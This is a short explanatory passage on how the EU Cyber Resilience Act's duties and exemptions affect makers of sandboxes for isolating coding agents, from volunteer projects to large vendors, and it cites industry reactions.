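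The concern about small projects is partly justified. Volunteers who give their work away are exempt, which should cover many of the free sandboxes for coding agents. But even a two-person company that sells a sandbox must produce a risk assessment and technical documentation. It must also normally provide at least five years of security support, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Some makers of new sandbox products may decide not to sell in Europe because of these requirements, which would leave developers with fewer ways to isolate an agent.

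Under the Act, small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for early warnings, and makers may release unfinished software for testing if they label it clearly and limit how long it is available. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate paperwork. Some businesses still object, and a German press release from November 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten*, calls for a slimmer law to relieve mid-sized companies.

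The largest coding agent vendors have much less reason to complain about the burden. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub have already built and documented sandboxes. Most of their remaining work is to make the sandboxes reliable enough to turn on by default.
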